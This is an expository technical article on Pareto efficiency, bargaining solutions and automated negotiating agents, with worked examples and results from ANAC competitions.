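# Pareto efficiency and self-interest in negotiating agents

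## Deals, preferences and the Pareto frontier

Pareto efficiency is a standard for judging agreements and other collective outcomes. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other possible deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. The idea comes from welfare economics and is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is now also commonly used in automated negotiation, the branch of computer science that builds software agents to bargain over prices, delivery dates or shares of a resource.

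A negotiating agent usually represents only one side. Two agents that each pursue their own gain may not reach a Pareto-efficient deal, one in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Even if they do, one side may still consider the deal unfair. Studying either problem requires an exact description of what the agents are bargaining over and of each agent's preferences.

### What a negotiation consists of

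*Automated Negotiation*, by Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, describes bargaining as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each issue adds a dimension to the space, each offer is a point or a region in it, and each agent is willing to accept agreements in some part of it. A deal is possible only if those parts overlap. However skilfully the agents bargain, they cannot create an overlap unless somebody alters the issues or changes an agent's preferences.

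Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible deals. Each agent $i$ has a utility function $u_i$, which gives every deal $\omega$ in $\Omega$ a number for how good it is by that agent's own preferences. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, starts with an ordering of the outcomes, ties allowed, and then notes that every utility function produces such an ordering. Many different utility functions produce the same ordering, which will matter when we add utilities.

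The agents also need to know what happens if the talks fail. The disagreement point $d = (d_A, d_B)$ is the pair of utilities that agents A and B get if they make no deal. Computer scientists often call an agent's own half of this pair its reservation value, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) defines the term in that way. A deal is individually rational when $u_i(\omega) \geq d_i$ for every agent, that is, when nobody would do better by walking away. (Jennings and colleagues also use the phrase of a whole set of bargaining rules, meaning rules that the participants do well to follow. Here it applies to deals.)

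### Ten units of X and ten of Y

Suppose that A and B have 10 units of a good X and 10 units of a good Y to divide between them, and that they can split both goods as finely as they like. A values a unit of X at 6 and a unit of Y at 1. B values them at 3 and 2. If A receives $x$ units of X and $y$ units of Y, and B takes the rest, the utilities are

$$u_A = 6x + y, \qquad u_B = 3(10 - x) + 2(10 - y) = 50 - 3x - 2y.$$

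If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), with A's utility written first. Every division is individually rational because none gives either agent a utility below zero.

A common model in the field values a deal by adding up the values of its parts. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* gives the general form, in which each agent assigns a weight to each issue, the weights sum to 1, and the utility of an offer is the weighted sum of how well it does on each issue. On that scale, A's weights are 6/7 for X and 1/7 for Y, and B's are 0.6 and 0.4. The model cannot represent goods that are useful only together, such as a left shoe and a right one.

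These are some of the divisions open to A and B:

| A receives | B receives | A's utility | B's utility | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 X and 10 Y | 0 | 50 | yes |
| 10 Y | 10 X | 10 | 30 | no |
| 5 X and 5 Y | 5 X and 5 Y | 35 | 25 | no |
| 7 X | 3 X and 10 Y | 42 | 29 | yes |
| 8⅓ X | 1⅔ X and 10 Y | 50 | 25 | yes |
| 10 X | 10 Y | 60 | 20 | yes |
| 10 X and 10 Y | nothing | 70 | 0 | yes |

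### Dominance and efficiency

The even split is a poor compromise, though it looks like the natural one. It gives A 35 and B 25. If A instead trades all 5 of its units of Y for 3⅓ more units of X, the result is (50, 25), so A gains 15 and B loses nothing.

Economists say that the second deal Pareto-dominates the first. One deal weakly dominates another when it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one, and strictly dominates it when it is better for every agent. So (50, 25) weakly dominates (35, 25), while (42, 29) strictly dominates it. Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) states the comparison in the strict form in its main text and adds the weak form in a footnote. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) requires only that no other outcome strictly dominates the agreed one.

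A deal $\omega$ is Pareto-efficient when no deal in $\Omega$ weakly dominates it. This is the stricter test, because it also rules out deals where one agent could gain without the other losing. The choice of test makes no difference in the X and Y example, since an agent who gains can always give the other a small part of the gain. It would matter if B had no use for Y. Giving B everything would then leave A with 0 and B with 30. No deal could give B more, so this one would pass the weaker test, but it would not be Pareto-efficient, because A could get 10 from Y without B losing anything.

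Nash's illustration shows how easily people can miss an improvement. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can barter but have no money. Nash sets the value of not trading to zero for both, so every number is a gain over keeping what they have. Under the values he assigns to the objects, swapping everything would gain Bill 10 and Jack 4. But if Bill keeps his box, Jack keeps his hat and they trade the rest, the gains rise to 12 and 5.

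### Finding the frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes. In the X and Y example, we can find it by comparing how much Y each agent would trade for a unit of X. A unit of X is worth 6 units of Y to A but only 1.5 to B. As long as A has some Y and B has some X, both gain by trading at a rate of 3 units of Y for one of X, because A values the X at more than 3 units of Y and B values it at less. The frontier therefore consists of the outcomes in which A has no Y or B has no X.

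Those are exactly the efficient deals, and a short calculation confirms it. For any division, $u_A + 2u_B = 100 - 3y$. The total can never exceed 100, and it reaches 100 whenever A holds no Y. A deal that dominated one of these would push the total above 100, which is impossible. In the same way $2u_A + u_B = 50 + 9x$, which peaks at 140 when A holds all the X. The frontier therefore consists of two straight pieces:

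$$u_B = 50 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_A \ \text{ for } 0 \leq u_A \leq 60, \qquad u_B = 140 - 2u_A \ \text{ for } 60 \leq u_A \leq 70.$$

The frontier runs from (0, 50) through (60, 20) to (70, 0). On the first segment, A acquires X, and B loses half a point for each point A gains. Once A has all of X, it starts to acquire Y, and B loses two points for each point A gains.

The same reasoning works for any number of divisible goods with additive values. The frontier is traced by giving goods to A in order of the ratio of A's value to B's, highest first. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a case with three goods, which one player values at 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 3, 2 and 1. Its frontier has three line segments, running from (0, 6) through (3, 5) and (5, 3) to (6, 0). Splitting every good equally gives (3, 3), but the players can reach (4, 4) if each takes all of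 its favourite good and they equally split the one they both value at 2.

When goods come only in whole units, a lottery can dominate a division that no other division dominates. If A takes 8 units of X and 1 of Y, the utilities are (49, 24), and no other whole-unit division dominates that. But the agents could agree to give all the Y to B and draw lots so that A gets 9 units of X with probability two thirds and 8 units with probability one third. This has an average value of 52 to A and 24 to B. Nash allows such lotteries throughout. They make the set of available utility pairs convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This requires utilities that do more than rank outcomes, because the utility of a lottery has to equal the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

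The disagreement point does not move the frontier, but it can rule out parts of it. If A had an offer elsewhere worth 30 and B had one worth 10, A would refuse any deal on the frontier to the left of (30, 35), and B would refuse any to the right of (65, 10). They would then have only the stretch between those points to bargain over.

### What efficiency leaves out

The deals (70, 0), (50, 25) and (0, 50) are equally efficient, although the first gives B nothing and the last gives A nothing. This illustrates Sen's remark that the Pareto criterion takes "no interest whatever in distributional issues". Individual rationality doesn't rule out (70, 0) either, because B would also get nothing without a deal.

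An efficient deal is not necessarily better than an inefficient one. The deal (70, 0) is efficient and the even split, (35, 25), is not, but neither dominates the other, because moving from the even split to (70, 0) would gain A 35 and lose B 25. Still, agents who settle for the even split because it is fair overlook better deals. Every point on the frontier from (35, 32.5) to (50, 25) is better than the even split for at least one agent and worse for neither. Choosing among these points requires a further principle, and economists have proposed bargaining solutions to try to supply one.

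### Creating value and claiming it

Self-interest can give negotiators a reason to seek efficient deals. Suppose that A and B care only about their own totals and are about to sign the even split. Both have a selfish reason to stop, since (42, 29) gives each of them a higher total. In this example, they have such a reason at every inefficient deal until they reach the frontier. Along the frontier their interests are opposed, because if both could gain by moving from one point to another, the first point would not be efficient.

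Negotiation scholars use "creating value" for moving towards the frontier and "claiming value" for competing over where on it to end up. *Negotiation Analysis*, a review of research that aims to give negotiators practical advice, describes an inherent tension between the two. The X and Y example shows where it comes from. Starting from the even split, A has 5 units of Y to trade, and neither side is worse off if A gives between 1.5 and 6 of them for each unit of X. At 1.5, A gets the whole gain and they finish at (50, 25), while at 6, B gets it and they finish at (35, 32.5). To see that the trade is worth making, they have to find out that A cares far more about X than B does. But once B knows how much A would give, B can hold out for close to 6. A therefore has a reason to hide how much it values X, even though they need that information to find the better deal.

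If A and B had only the X to divide, they could not create value, because every complete division would be efficient and each unit that one gained the other would lose. For this reason, the Harvard Program on Negotiation, in *value creation*, tells people haggling over a used car to look for issues besides price to bring in. It also reminds them that a collaborative negotiator still has to claim a fair share of the value created.

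Self-interest therefore gives agents a reason to reach the frontier, but they may still miss it if they bluff, misjudge each other or run out of time. Where one side can dictate terms, the result may be efficient but one-sided. For example, a selfish A with that power would choose (70, 0).

### Whose utility?

A self-interested agent chooses only according to its own utility. For a software agent, we need to know where that utility came from, because it may differ from the interests of its principal (the person it represents) and from the reward used to train the agent.

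An agent can bargain competently and still get a poor deal for its principal if it has the wrong preferences. Jennings and colleagues warn that people find it extremely hard to state their preferences over outcomes consistently, let alone as numbers, once a deal involves several issues. For example, A's principal might value X at 6 per unit and Y at 1, while a careless questionnaire has left the agent with 3.5 for each. By the agent's numbers, the deal that gives A all the Y and B all the X is worth 35 to A and 30 to B, and no other deal dominates it. By the principal's own values, it is worth only 10 to A. A could have taken 6⅔ units of X instead, worth 40 to the principal, and left B the rest without making B worse off.

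An agent may accurately record what a person asks for and still miss what is good for them. *Negotiation Analysis* separates the parties' underlying interests from the positions they take. Sen goes further and argues that desires themselves can mislead, because people who have long been deprived may adjust their wishes to what seems feasible and still be deprived. An agent that took these modest wishes at face value would settle early and report a good result.

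An agent's reward can also differ from its principal's utility. A reward-maximising agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes behaviour more likely when it raises a numerical score. The designer chooses the score, which may not track anyone's utility. If A's agent scores one point for any agreement and none for a breakdown, the even split and (60, 20) earn it the same score. If its score is A's utility minus B's, it will turn down (36, 32) in favour of (35, 25), because the margin is 4 in the first deal and 10 in the second, even though the first is better for both principals. Researchers who claim that trained agents "bargained efficiently" therefore need to specify whose utilities or scores they used to measure efficiency.

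### When utilities can be added

Dominance compares deals using each agent's utilities separately, but adding A's utility to B's requires a common scale. Nash's theory doesn't provide one, because replacing an agent's utility function $u$ with $au + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Setting the utility of no deal to zero fixes $b$ but not $a$, so we can triple all of B's utilities. The same divisions remain efficient, but the division with the largest total changes. Before the tripling, it was (60, 20), with a total of 80. That deal is now (60, 60), with a total of 120, while giving everything to B yields (0, 150), with a total of 150.

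Many economists concluded from difficulties of this kind that adding up different people's utilities is meaningless. Sen recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession in the 1930s that comparing one person's utility with another's has no scientific basis. The Pareto criterion then became central to welfare economics, he says, largely because it doesn't require such comparisons. Sen thinks economists went too far in rejecting them. He observes that nobody has much difficulty judging that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost. He proposes partial comparability, which allows rough comparisons, within limits, between one person's gains and another's.

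A rough exchange rate between the agents' scales is often enough to identify the deal with the largest total. In the X and Y example, (60, 20) has the largest total as long as a point on B's original scale counts for more than half a point on A's and less than two. The total does not reflect how the agents share it, so a concern for equality would have to be added separately.

Money is a more practical measure of gains. Nash notes that the parties can use it this way when they have a common medium of exchange and each one's utility rises roughly linearly with the amount of money over the range at stake. The surplus is then the total gain that a deal creates over no deal. Payments between the parties also enlarge the set of possible deals and move the frontier outward. If A and B can pay each other in a currency that both value at one point per unit, the largest surplus they can create is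 80, by giving A all the X and B all the Y. They can then divide the 80 with a payment in either direction. The deal at (50, 25) now falls short of the frontier, because A could take all the X, leave B all the Y and pay B 7, which would give them (53, 27).

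## How automated negotiators search for efficient deals

In the X and Y example, we could find the frontier because we knew what both agents wanted. A negotiating program usually knows only its own side's preferences, so it has to look for better deals by exchanging offers.

*Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) distinguishes the protocol, the communication rules both agents follow, from each agent's strategy, which covers when to accept, how quickly to concede, which offers to send and whether to keep negotiating. Many programs also estimate the other side's preferences.

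### Taking turns against a deadline

Most programs follow the alternating-offers protocol. One agent makes an opening offer. The other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away, and they keep taking turns until one accepts, one leaves or time runs out. Without a deal, each agent gets its disagreement utility. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the rulebook for the main league of the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, sets the same rules.

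The deadline in the 2026 league is a known number of rounds. In 2011 and 2012, each pair of agents shared three minutes, according to Williams's *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (2012). An agent that spent longer calculating each offer could therefore make fewer of them. Deals can also lose value with delay. Williams multiplies a deal's utility by $\delta^t$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and $\delta$ is at most 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, a deal worth 42 at the start is worth 29.7 halfway through.

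An offer normally covers every issue at once. If A and B settled X first and Y afterwards, A could not offer Y in return for more X, the trade that benefits them both. Williams cites Fatima and colleagues, who compared negotiating all issues as a package with negotiating each one separately, either at the same time or in sequence. When both agents played their best strategies, only the package approach guaranteed Pareto-efficient offers.

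In some early mechanisms, the agents made offers simultaneously. Rosenschein and Zlotkin described one in *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which the multi-agent research foundation IFAAMAS (2026) recently honoured for its influence. Much of the earlier research had assumed that agents shared a goal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits Rosenschein and Zlotkin with an early classification of negotiation problems as task-oriented, state-oriented or worth-oriented. The X and Y example is worth-oriented because the agents put a value on every possible outcome.

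In their monotonic concession protocol, both agents make an offer in each round. Neither may make an offer that is worse for the other side than its previous one, and the talks fail if neither concedes. To decide who should concede, Rosenschein and Zlotkin borrowed a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent calculates what fraction of its own demand it would lose by accepting the other's offer:

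$$K_A = \frac{u_A(\text{A's offer}) - u_A(\text{B's offer})}{u_A(\text{A's offer})}.$$

The agent with the smaller fraction concedes, because it has more to lose from a breakdown. If A proposes (60, 20) and B proposes (35, 32.5), then $K_A$ is 0.42 and $K_B$ is 0.38, so B should concede. But each agent needs to know the other's utilities to compare the fractions. If both have to guess, each may conclude that the other should concede, and they lose the deal.

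### How much to demand

Other concession rules need only the agent's own utility function and a clock. They set a target, which is the utility the agent currently asks for. Williams discusses a standard rule that goes back to work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings in 1998:

$$U(t) = U_0 - (U_0 - U_{\min})\,t^{1/\beta}.$$

The target starts at $U_0$ and falls to a floor, $U_{\min}$, at the deadline, and $\beta$ controls the timing of the fall. Suppose that A opens at 70, its best possible result, and will go down to 0, its disagreement utility. With $\beta = 1$, the target falls steadily and reaches 35 halfway through. With $\beta = 0.2$, it is still 67.8 at the halfway point, and most of the fall comes near the end. With $\beta = 5$, it is already down to 9.1 by then. Researchers call agents with $\beta$ above 1 "conceders" and those with $\beta$ below 1 "Boulware" agents, after a General Electric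 executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers.

An agent can also respond to its opponent. Under a tit-for-tat rule, it concedes roughly as much as the other side has just conceded.

The acceptance rule often works the same way as the concession rule. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran nine designs against each other in a simulated freight market. Their simplest agent accepts any offer that reaches a threshold, which falls over time, and on its last turn it accepts anything that clears its floor. If A used its target as the threshold, then halfway through the negotiation it would accept an offer worth 36 with $\beta = 1$, but not with $\beta = 0.2$.

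### Which of several equally good offers to make

Many divisions give A exactly its target of 35. A can take 5 units of each good, 5⅚ units of X alone, or 4⅙ units of X and all 10 units of Y. These divisions are worth 25, 32.5 and 17.5 to B, respectively.

*Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré, 2006) therefore treats concession and the search for efficiency as separate decisions. A concession strategy sets the utility that an agent asks for, and a Pareto-search method chooses among the offers that provide it. A can improve its offer to B in either way, but only conceding lowers A's own utility. If A cuts its demand from 5 units of each good to 4 of each, the result moves from (35, 25) to (28, 30), so A loses 7 points and B gains 5. By searching, A can give B 7.5 more points without losing any itself.

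The search starts from the even split. A gives up a unit of Y and asks for a sixth of a unit of X, which keeps its own utility at 35. B gains 2 points from the Y and loses half a point from the X, for a net gain of 1.5. After five such trades A has no Y left, and the outcome has moved from (35, 25) to (35, 32.5), which is on the frontier. A gets nothing directly from B's extra points, but B is now more likely to accept a deal that still meets A's target of 35.

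A can work out this rate of exchange from its own values, but those values don't show which way to trade. If B valued X ten times as much as Y, each of these trades would hurt B, and A should offer X for Y instead. A needs some clue to what B wants, which B's offers can provide.

### Searching near the other side's last offer

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed looking for offers that resemble the opponent's last one. Their program makes several versions of that offer, each changed slightly to raise the program's own utility, and keeps the version most similar to the opponent's offer. It repeats the process until it reaches its target utility.

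Somefun and colleagues adapt the idea to issues that vary continuously, such as prices. From the offers that exactly meet its target, the agent picks the one closest to the opponent's last offer. They call this "orthogonal" search. On a graph of the amounts of X and Y, the offers that give A 35 form a straight line, and the shortest path from B's offer meets that line at a right angle.

Suppose that A insists on a deal worth 35 to it and B on one worth 32.5. The only deal that satisfies both gives A 5⅚ units of X and no Y. A first asks for 5 units of each. B responds with the nearest division worth 32.5 to itself, which gives A 3.27 units of X and 3.85 of Y. A then proposes the division nearest to B's offer that is worth 35 to A, which gives A 5.14 units of X and 4.16 of Y. Neither agent knows the other's values, yet A's offer is now worth 26.3 to B instead of 25. Each further exchange cuts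 the amount of Y that A asks for by about 17%, which is slow enough that A still asks for 2 units of Y in its sixth offer.

The method also depends on how closeness is measured. Measuring Y in dozens instead of single units would change which offer is nearest. Some issues have no agreed measure. Williams gives the example of a car's colour, where one side may consider red and orange similar and the other may not.

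Somefun and colleagues add a "derivative follower" to speed up the search. The agent finds the orthogonal offer and then moves a step further along its line. If this brings the opponent's next offer closer, the agent continues in the same direction with larger steps. Otherwise, it reverses direction and takes smaller steps.

They tested these methods on a seller and a customer negotiating a subscription with a fixed fee and a price per item. Both sides could gain by trading one charge against the other because they had different expectations of how much the customer would buy. For each combination of strategies, the researchers ran 5,000 simulated negotiations with random preferences. They then measured how much more the customer could have gained at no cost to the seller. These are some of the averages, where lower is better:

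| Customer's concessions | Orthogonal search, with a follower for the seller only | Random choice by both | Follower for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| 20 points a round | 14.2 | 27.6 | 48.0 |
| 80 points a round | 35.2 | 44.5 | 72.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20.7 | 35.9 | 34.5 |

When only one agent used the follower, deals fell short of the frontier by 1 to 4% of the largest possible inefficiency. Picking at random among the offers that met the target did surprisingly well, at 3 to 6%, probably because agents refuse most bad offers and the first deal that satisfies both is usually near the frontier. When both agents used the follower, the results were worse than random picking for five of the eight concession strategies tested. The follower relies on a consistent response from the other side, and two followers disrupt each other's signals.

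Fast concessions also made the deals less efficient, because the agents often agreed before the search had finished. They made offers harder to interpret too, because an agent can't tell whether the other side has conceded or just found a trade that leaves that side no worse off.

The test involved only two issues, and the customer always had a large enough budget for a deal, so it can't show how often negotiations using these methods would break down. Somefun and colleagues acknowledge that a fully rational agent in a one-off negotiation would not necessarily use the methods. They expect the methods to appeal more to a seller who wants customers to come back.

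### Computing the frontier

If A knew B's values, it could skip the search. It would take the goods in the order that traces the frontier and stop when it reached its target, which here means 5⅚ units of X. *Pareto-optimal algorithm in bilateral automated negotiation* presents a greedy method for producing efficient offers at any target. Once the issues are in the right order, the computation grows in proportion to their number, and sorting them adds little.

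When the list of possible deals is short, a program can compare them all. It sorts them by A's utility, highest first, and breaks ties by putting the deal that is better for B first. It then goes down the list and keeps each deal that gives B more than every deal above it. The deals it keeps form the frontier.

The list of possible deals grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten issues with five options each allow almost 10 million deals, and 20 such issues allow about 95 trillion. Additive utilities make the search easier. For example, a program can find the deal with the highest total utility by choosing the best option on each issue separately. This fails when the issues are interdependent, because the best choice on one issue then depends on the others. In Williams's car example, air conditioning adds less utility to a convertible. In such cases, the program may have to examine whole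 combinations.

The 2025 league made this problem central. One "center" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents in turn, and its payoff depended on the combination of deals (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*). For instance, a buyer might want exactly ten units in total. With eight sellers and 11 possible quantities from each, it would face 214 million combinations.

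The organisers report that the memory needed for these combinations was the biggest challenge. RUFL built a tree of possible future deals but searched it only to a limited depth. SAC Agent tied with RUFL for first place, even though it treated each deal as if no others would follow. It used reinforcement learning to set its concession rate.

### Estimating the other side's preferences

Instead of reacting only to the last offer, an agent can build a model of its opponent from all the offers so far. In a Bayesian model, it lists the types of opponent it might be facing, assigns each type $\tau$ a probability and updates it after every offer $o$:

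$$P(\tau \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)}{P(o)}.$$

When the opponent makes an offer, the program raises the probability of each set of preferences that would have made that offer likely. The program must therefore make assumptions about how its opponent bids, as well as what the opponent might want.

The number of possible opponent types can also be a problem. Five issues, each with five possible weights and three possible shapes for its value function, give 759,375 types. Williams describes how Hindriks and Tykhonov reduced the number of possibilities by estimating only the order of the issues' importance, which a fixed formula turns into weights, and by treating the shapes separately. That leaves 120 orderings and 15 shapes, three for each issue.

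For two issues, the formula gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If B used it to model A, B could correctly learn that A cares more about X, but it would estimate that A would give up at most 2 units of Y for a unit of X, when A would actually give up as many as 6. B needs at least 1.5 units of Y in return for a unit of X, so it would still look for the right trade, but it would greatly underestimate the possible gain.

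A larger error can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose A believes that B values a unit of Y at 0.2, when the true value is 2. Holding its own utility at 35, A would offer B 5⅚ units of X and keep all the Y, expecting to raise B's utility from 16 to 17.5. B's utility would actually fall from 25 to 17.5. A still gets 35 if B accepts, but B is more likely to refuse, and A would then have to concede more or risk having no deal.

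Opponents may also cause such errors deliberately. In an example from ANAC's 2026 rules, Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If they negotiate openly, Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas and they split the apples. If Anna pretends that she also likes bananas best, she can present giving them up as a sacrifice and get all the apples in return. Bart loses his half of the apples because he is wrong about Anna's preferences, but the deal is still Pareto-efficient if their values are additive.

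Automated negotiators do not always need opponent models. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues recount that MiCRO, a simple strategy designed by Dave de Jonge, outperformed the strongest entrants from four ANAC competitions without modelling its opponents. MiCRO ranks the possible deals by its own utility and moves to its next-best deal only when the opponent has made a new offer. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* extends the strategy to more than two parties. MiCRO's success may reflect the competitions' simple additive utilities more than the value of opponent modelling in general.

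### What tournaments reward

In the first three ANAC competitions, an agent's score was its average utility across all its negotiations. Researchers also use measures that take the other side into account:

- The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.
- The distance to the frontier measures wasted gains. For the even split, (35, 25), the nearest point on the frontier is (38, 31), which is 6.7 points away.
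- The distance to a fair point also penalises one-sided deals. The 2025 organisers used the distance to the solution that Nash proposed.

*ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes an agent entered in a 2022 competition, lists the sum of both agents' utilities as one of two measures used that year. Sums and distances depend on how each agent's utilities are scaled, so competitions usually scale them from 0 to 1.

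These measures can rank two agents differently. Suppose both play A's role against the same varied opponents. The tough agent always insists on (60, 20) and gets it 70% of the time, while the flexible agent always agrees on (40, 30).

| | Tough agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 100% |
| Average own utility | 42 | 40 |
| Opponents' average utility | 14 | 30 |
| Sum | 56 | 70 |
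| Distance of its deals to the frontier | 0 | 0 |

The tough agent does best on its own utility, although three in ten of its negotiations leave both sides with nothing. Measuring the distance to the Pareto frontier only for completed deals would exclude these failures.

Something similar seems to have happened in a small practice run in May 2026. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) ranks a Boulware agent first, with an average score of 5,075, although it scored zero in at least a quarter of its 280 negotiations, presumably because talks broke down. The default agent averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446.

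Agents ranked by their own gains do not always do best by bargaining hard. In the 2025 supply-chain league, agents run simulated factories and compete on profit. The factories must buy and sell every day, so they lose money when talks fail. AlmostEqualAgent, which tried to reach agreements quickly by sharing the surplus in proportion, was one of three joint winners in a track where the goods were perishable.

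The 2026 main league went further by rewarding deception. A's score for a deal $\omega$ is

$$\frac{u_A(\omega) - d_A}{\max u_A - d_A} + \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_A + \tau_B},$$

where $\tau_A$, between 0 and 1, measures how accurately A estimated B's preferences, and $\tau_B$ does the same for B. The agents share one point for accuracy, so an agent loses if it makes itself easier to read. Moving from (35, 25) to (42, 29) would raise A's first term from 0.5 to 0.6. But suppose that A revealed enough in finding this trade to raise B's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, while its own stayed at 0.6. A's share of the accuracy point would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the better deal would have gained it nothing.

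ANAC announced the 2026 winners in Bremen on August 20. On the season's final practice leaderboard on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* page, ChangAgent led with 5,154 points and the default agent came last with 1,245.

An agent's rank also depends on whom it meets. RUFL and SAC Agent tied for first place in the 2025 final with 0.399, ahead of UFunAtAgent with 0.382. Yet ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) places UFunAtAgent only eleventh among the 12 finalists on their qualification scores. In the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, none of the nine designs led in every condition. One carrier agent, trained only in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce instead, the share of negotiations in which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%. (Language models mostly lost to the two strongest designs.)

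Researchers therefore also test an agent against copies of itself. In the example above, the tough agent does well only because most of its opponents concede. If a copy playing B's role held out for 40, the two would never agree and both would always score zero, because B can get at most 20 when A gets 60. Flexible agents that settle on (40, 30) would do as well against copies as they did in the tournament. If many people adopted the winning program, it would often face itself, so its score against copies would be a better guide to how well it served them than its original tournament rank.

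Williams compares self-play results with the highest possible sum of utilities. He also tests whether an agent would gain by abandoning a strategy that others are using. He finds that, in scenarios where delay greatly reduces utility, an agent using his strategy could not do better by switching to any of the other top four strategies.

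## Rules for choosing a fair point on the frontier

A and B still have to choose a point on the frontier. A bargaining solution is a fixed rule for choosing one outcome, based on the possible deals and the disagreement point. The agents could agree on a rule in advance, or an arbitrator could apply one for them.

Three of the four most common rules measure each agent's gain from the disagreement point. One of those three also uses each agent's ideal, the most it could get from any individually rational deal. These ideals, $a_A$ and $a_B$, are 70 and 50 in the X and Y example.

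- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, $(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal that gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible gain, so that $\frac{u_A - d_A}{a_A - d_A} = \frac{u_B - d_B}{a_B - d_B}$.
- The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain, $u_A - d_A = u_B - d_B$, and makes it as large as possible.
- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, $u_A + u_B$.

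With a disagreement point of (0, 0), all four results lie on the first segment of the frontier, where B gets all the Y and $u_B = 50 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_A$. The Nash product is $u_A(50 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_A)$, which peaks at $u_A = 50$. Setting $u_A/70 = u_B/50$ gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and setting $u_A = u_B$ gives the egalitarian one. The sum $u_A + u_B$ is largest when A has all the X.

| Rule | Utilities (A, B) | Units of X for A | A's share of its ideal | B's share of its ideal |
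|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 25) | 8.33 | 71% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (41.2, 29.4) | 6.86 | 59% | 59% |
| Egalitarian | (33.3, 33.3) | 5.56 | 48% | 67% |
| Utilitarian | (60, 20) | 10 | 86% | 40% |

An instruction to find a "fair and efficient" deal doesn't specify a single deal, because the utilitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules choose different ones. A prefers their results in that order, and B prefers them in the reverse order. Compared with the even split, (35, 25), A would be worse off with the egalitarian deal and B with the utilitarian one.

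Self-interested agents can argue over which fairness rule to use instead of over the deal itself. Nalebuff (2019) took part in a negotiation with a partner 2,000 times the size of his own side over $5 million of savings. He observes that when two views of fairness lead to different outcomes, each party adopts the one that favours it.

Some economists have modelled the choice of rule as a game. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a version by Eric van Damme in which each agent names a rule. If the two rules conflict, the set of deals shrinks so that neither agent can get more than its own rule gave it, and the agents apply their rules again. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone) is for both to name Nash's. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms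 as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, instead asks which norms a society could most easily sustain when breaking them is costly. Depending on his assumptions about those costs, the answer is Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or an equal split of the money.

### Why Nash multiplies the gains

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two utilities, so no small change from it gives one side a larger percentage gain than the other side's percentage loss. At the Nash solution, (50, 25), A can gain one point if B loses half a point, and each change is 2% of what that side has. At the egalitarian deal, one more point for A would raise A's utility by 3% and lower B's by only 1.5%. At (60, 20), half a point more for B would raise B's utility by 2.5% and lower A's by 1.7%.

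Nash did not start from percentages, however. He laid down four conditions, or axioms, and showed that only the product meets them all:

- Efficiency: no other deal is better for both agents. Without this condition, the rule could always leave the agents with no deal.
- Symmetry: if the possible utility pairs stay the same when the agents swap places, both get the same utility. Without it, a rule that always gave A as much as possible would pass the other tests.
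- Scale invariance: multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or moving their zero, doesn't change the deal. Without it, B could get a different division just because somebody recorded its preferences in different units.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks a deal and some of the other deals then become unavailable, it still picks the same one. Without it, losing an option that nobody was going to use could reopen a settled agreement.

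The X and Y example shows how these conditions lead to the product. By scale invariance, we can divide A's utilities by 50 and B's by 25, so that (50, 25) becomes (1, 1). We found earlier that $u_A + 2u_B$ never exceeds 100, so on the new scales the two utilities never add up to more than 2.

The next step uses a larger problem in which every pair of non-negative utilities adding up to 2 or less is available. These pairs form a symmetric triangle, so by symmetry and efficiency the solution is (1, 1). The real problem is this triangle with one corner cut off, because A can never get more than 70, or 1.4 on the new scale. Since (1, 1) is still available after the cut, it is still the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Undoing the rescaling gives (50, 25).

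The same argument works for any convex set of utility pairs. We can rescale the set so that the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). If some other pair added up to more than 2, a lottery with a small chance of that pair and a large chance of (1, 1) would give expected utilities with a product above 1, contradicting the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product.

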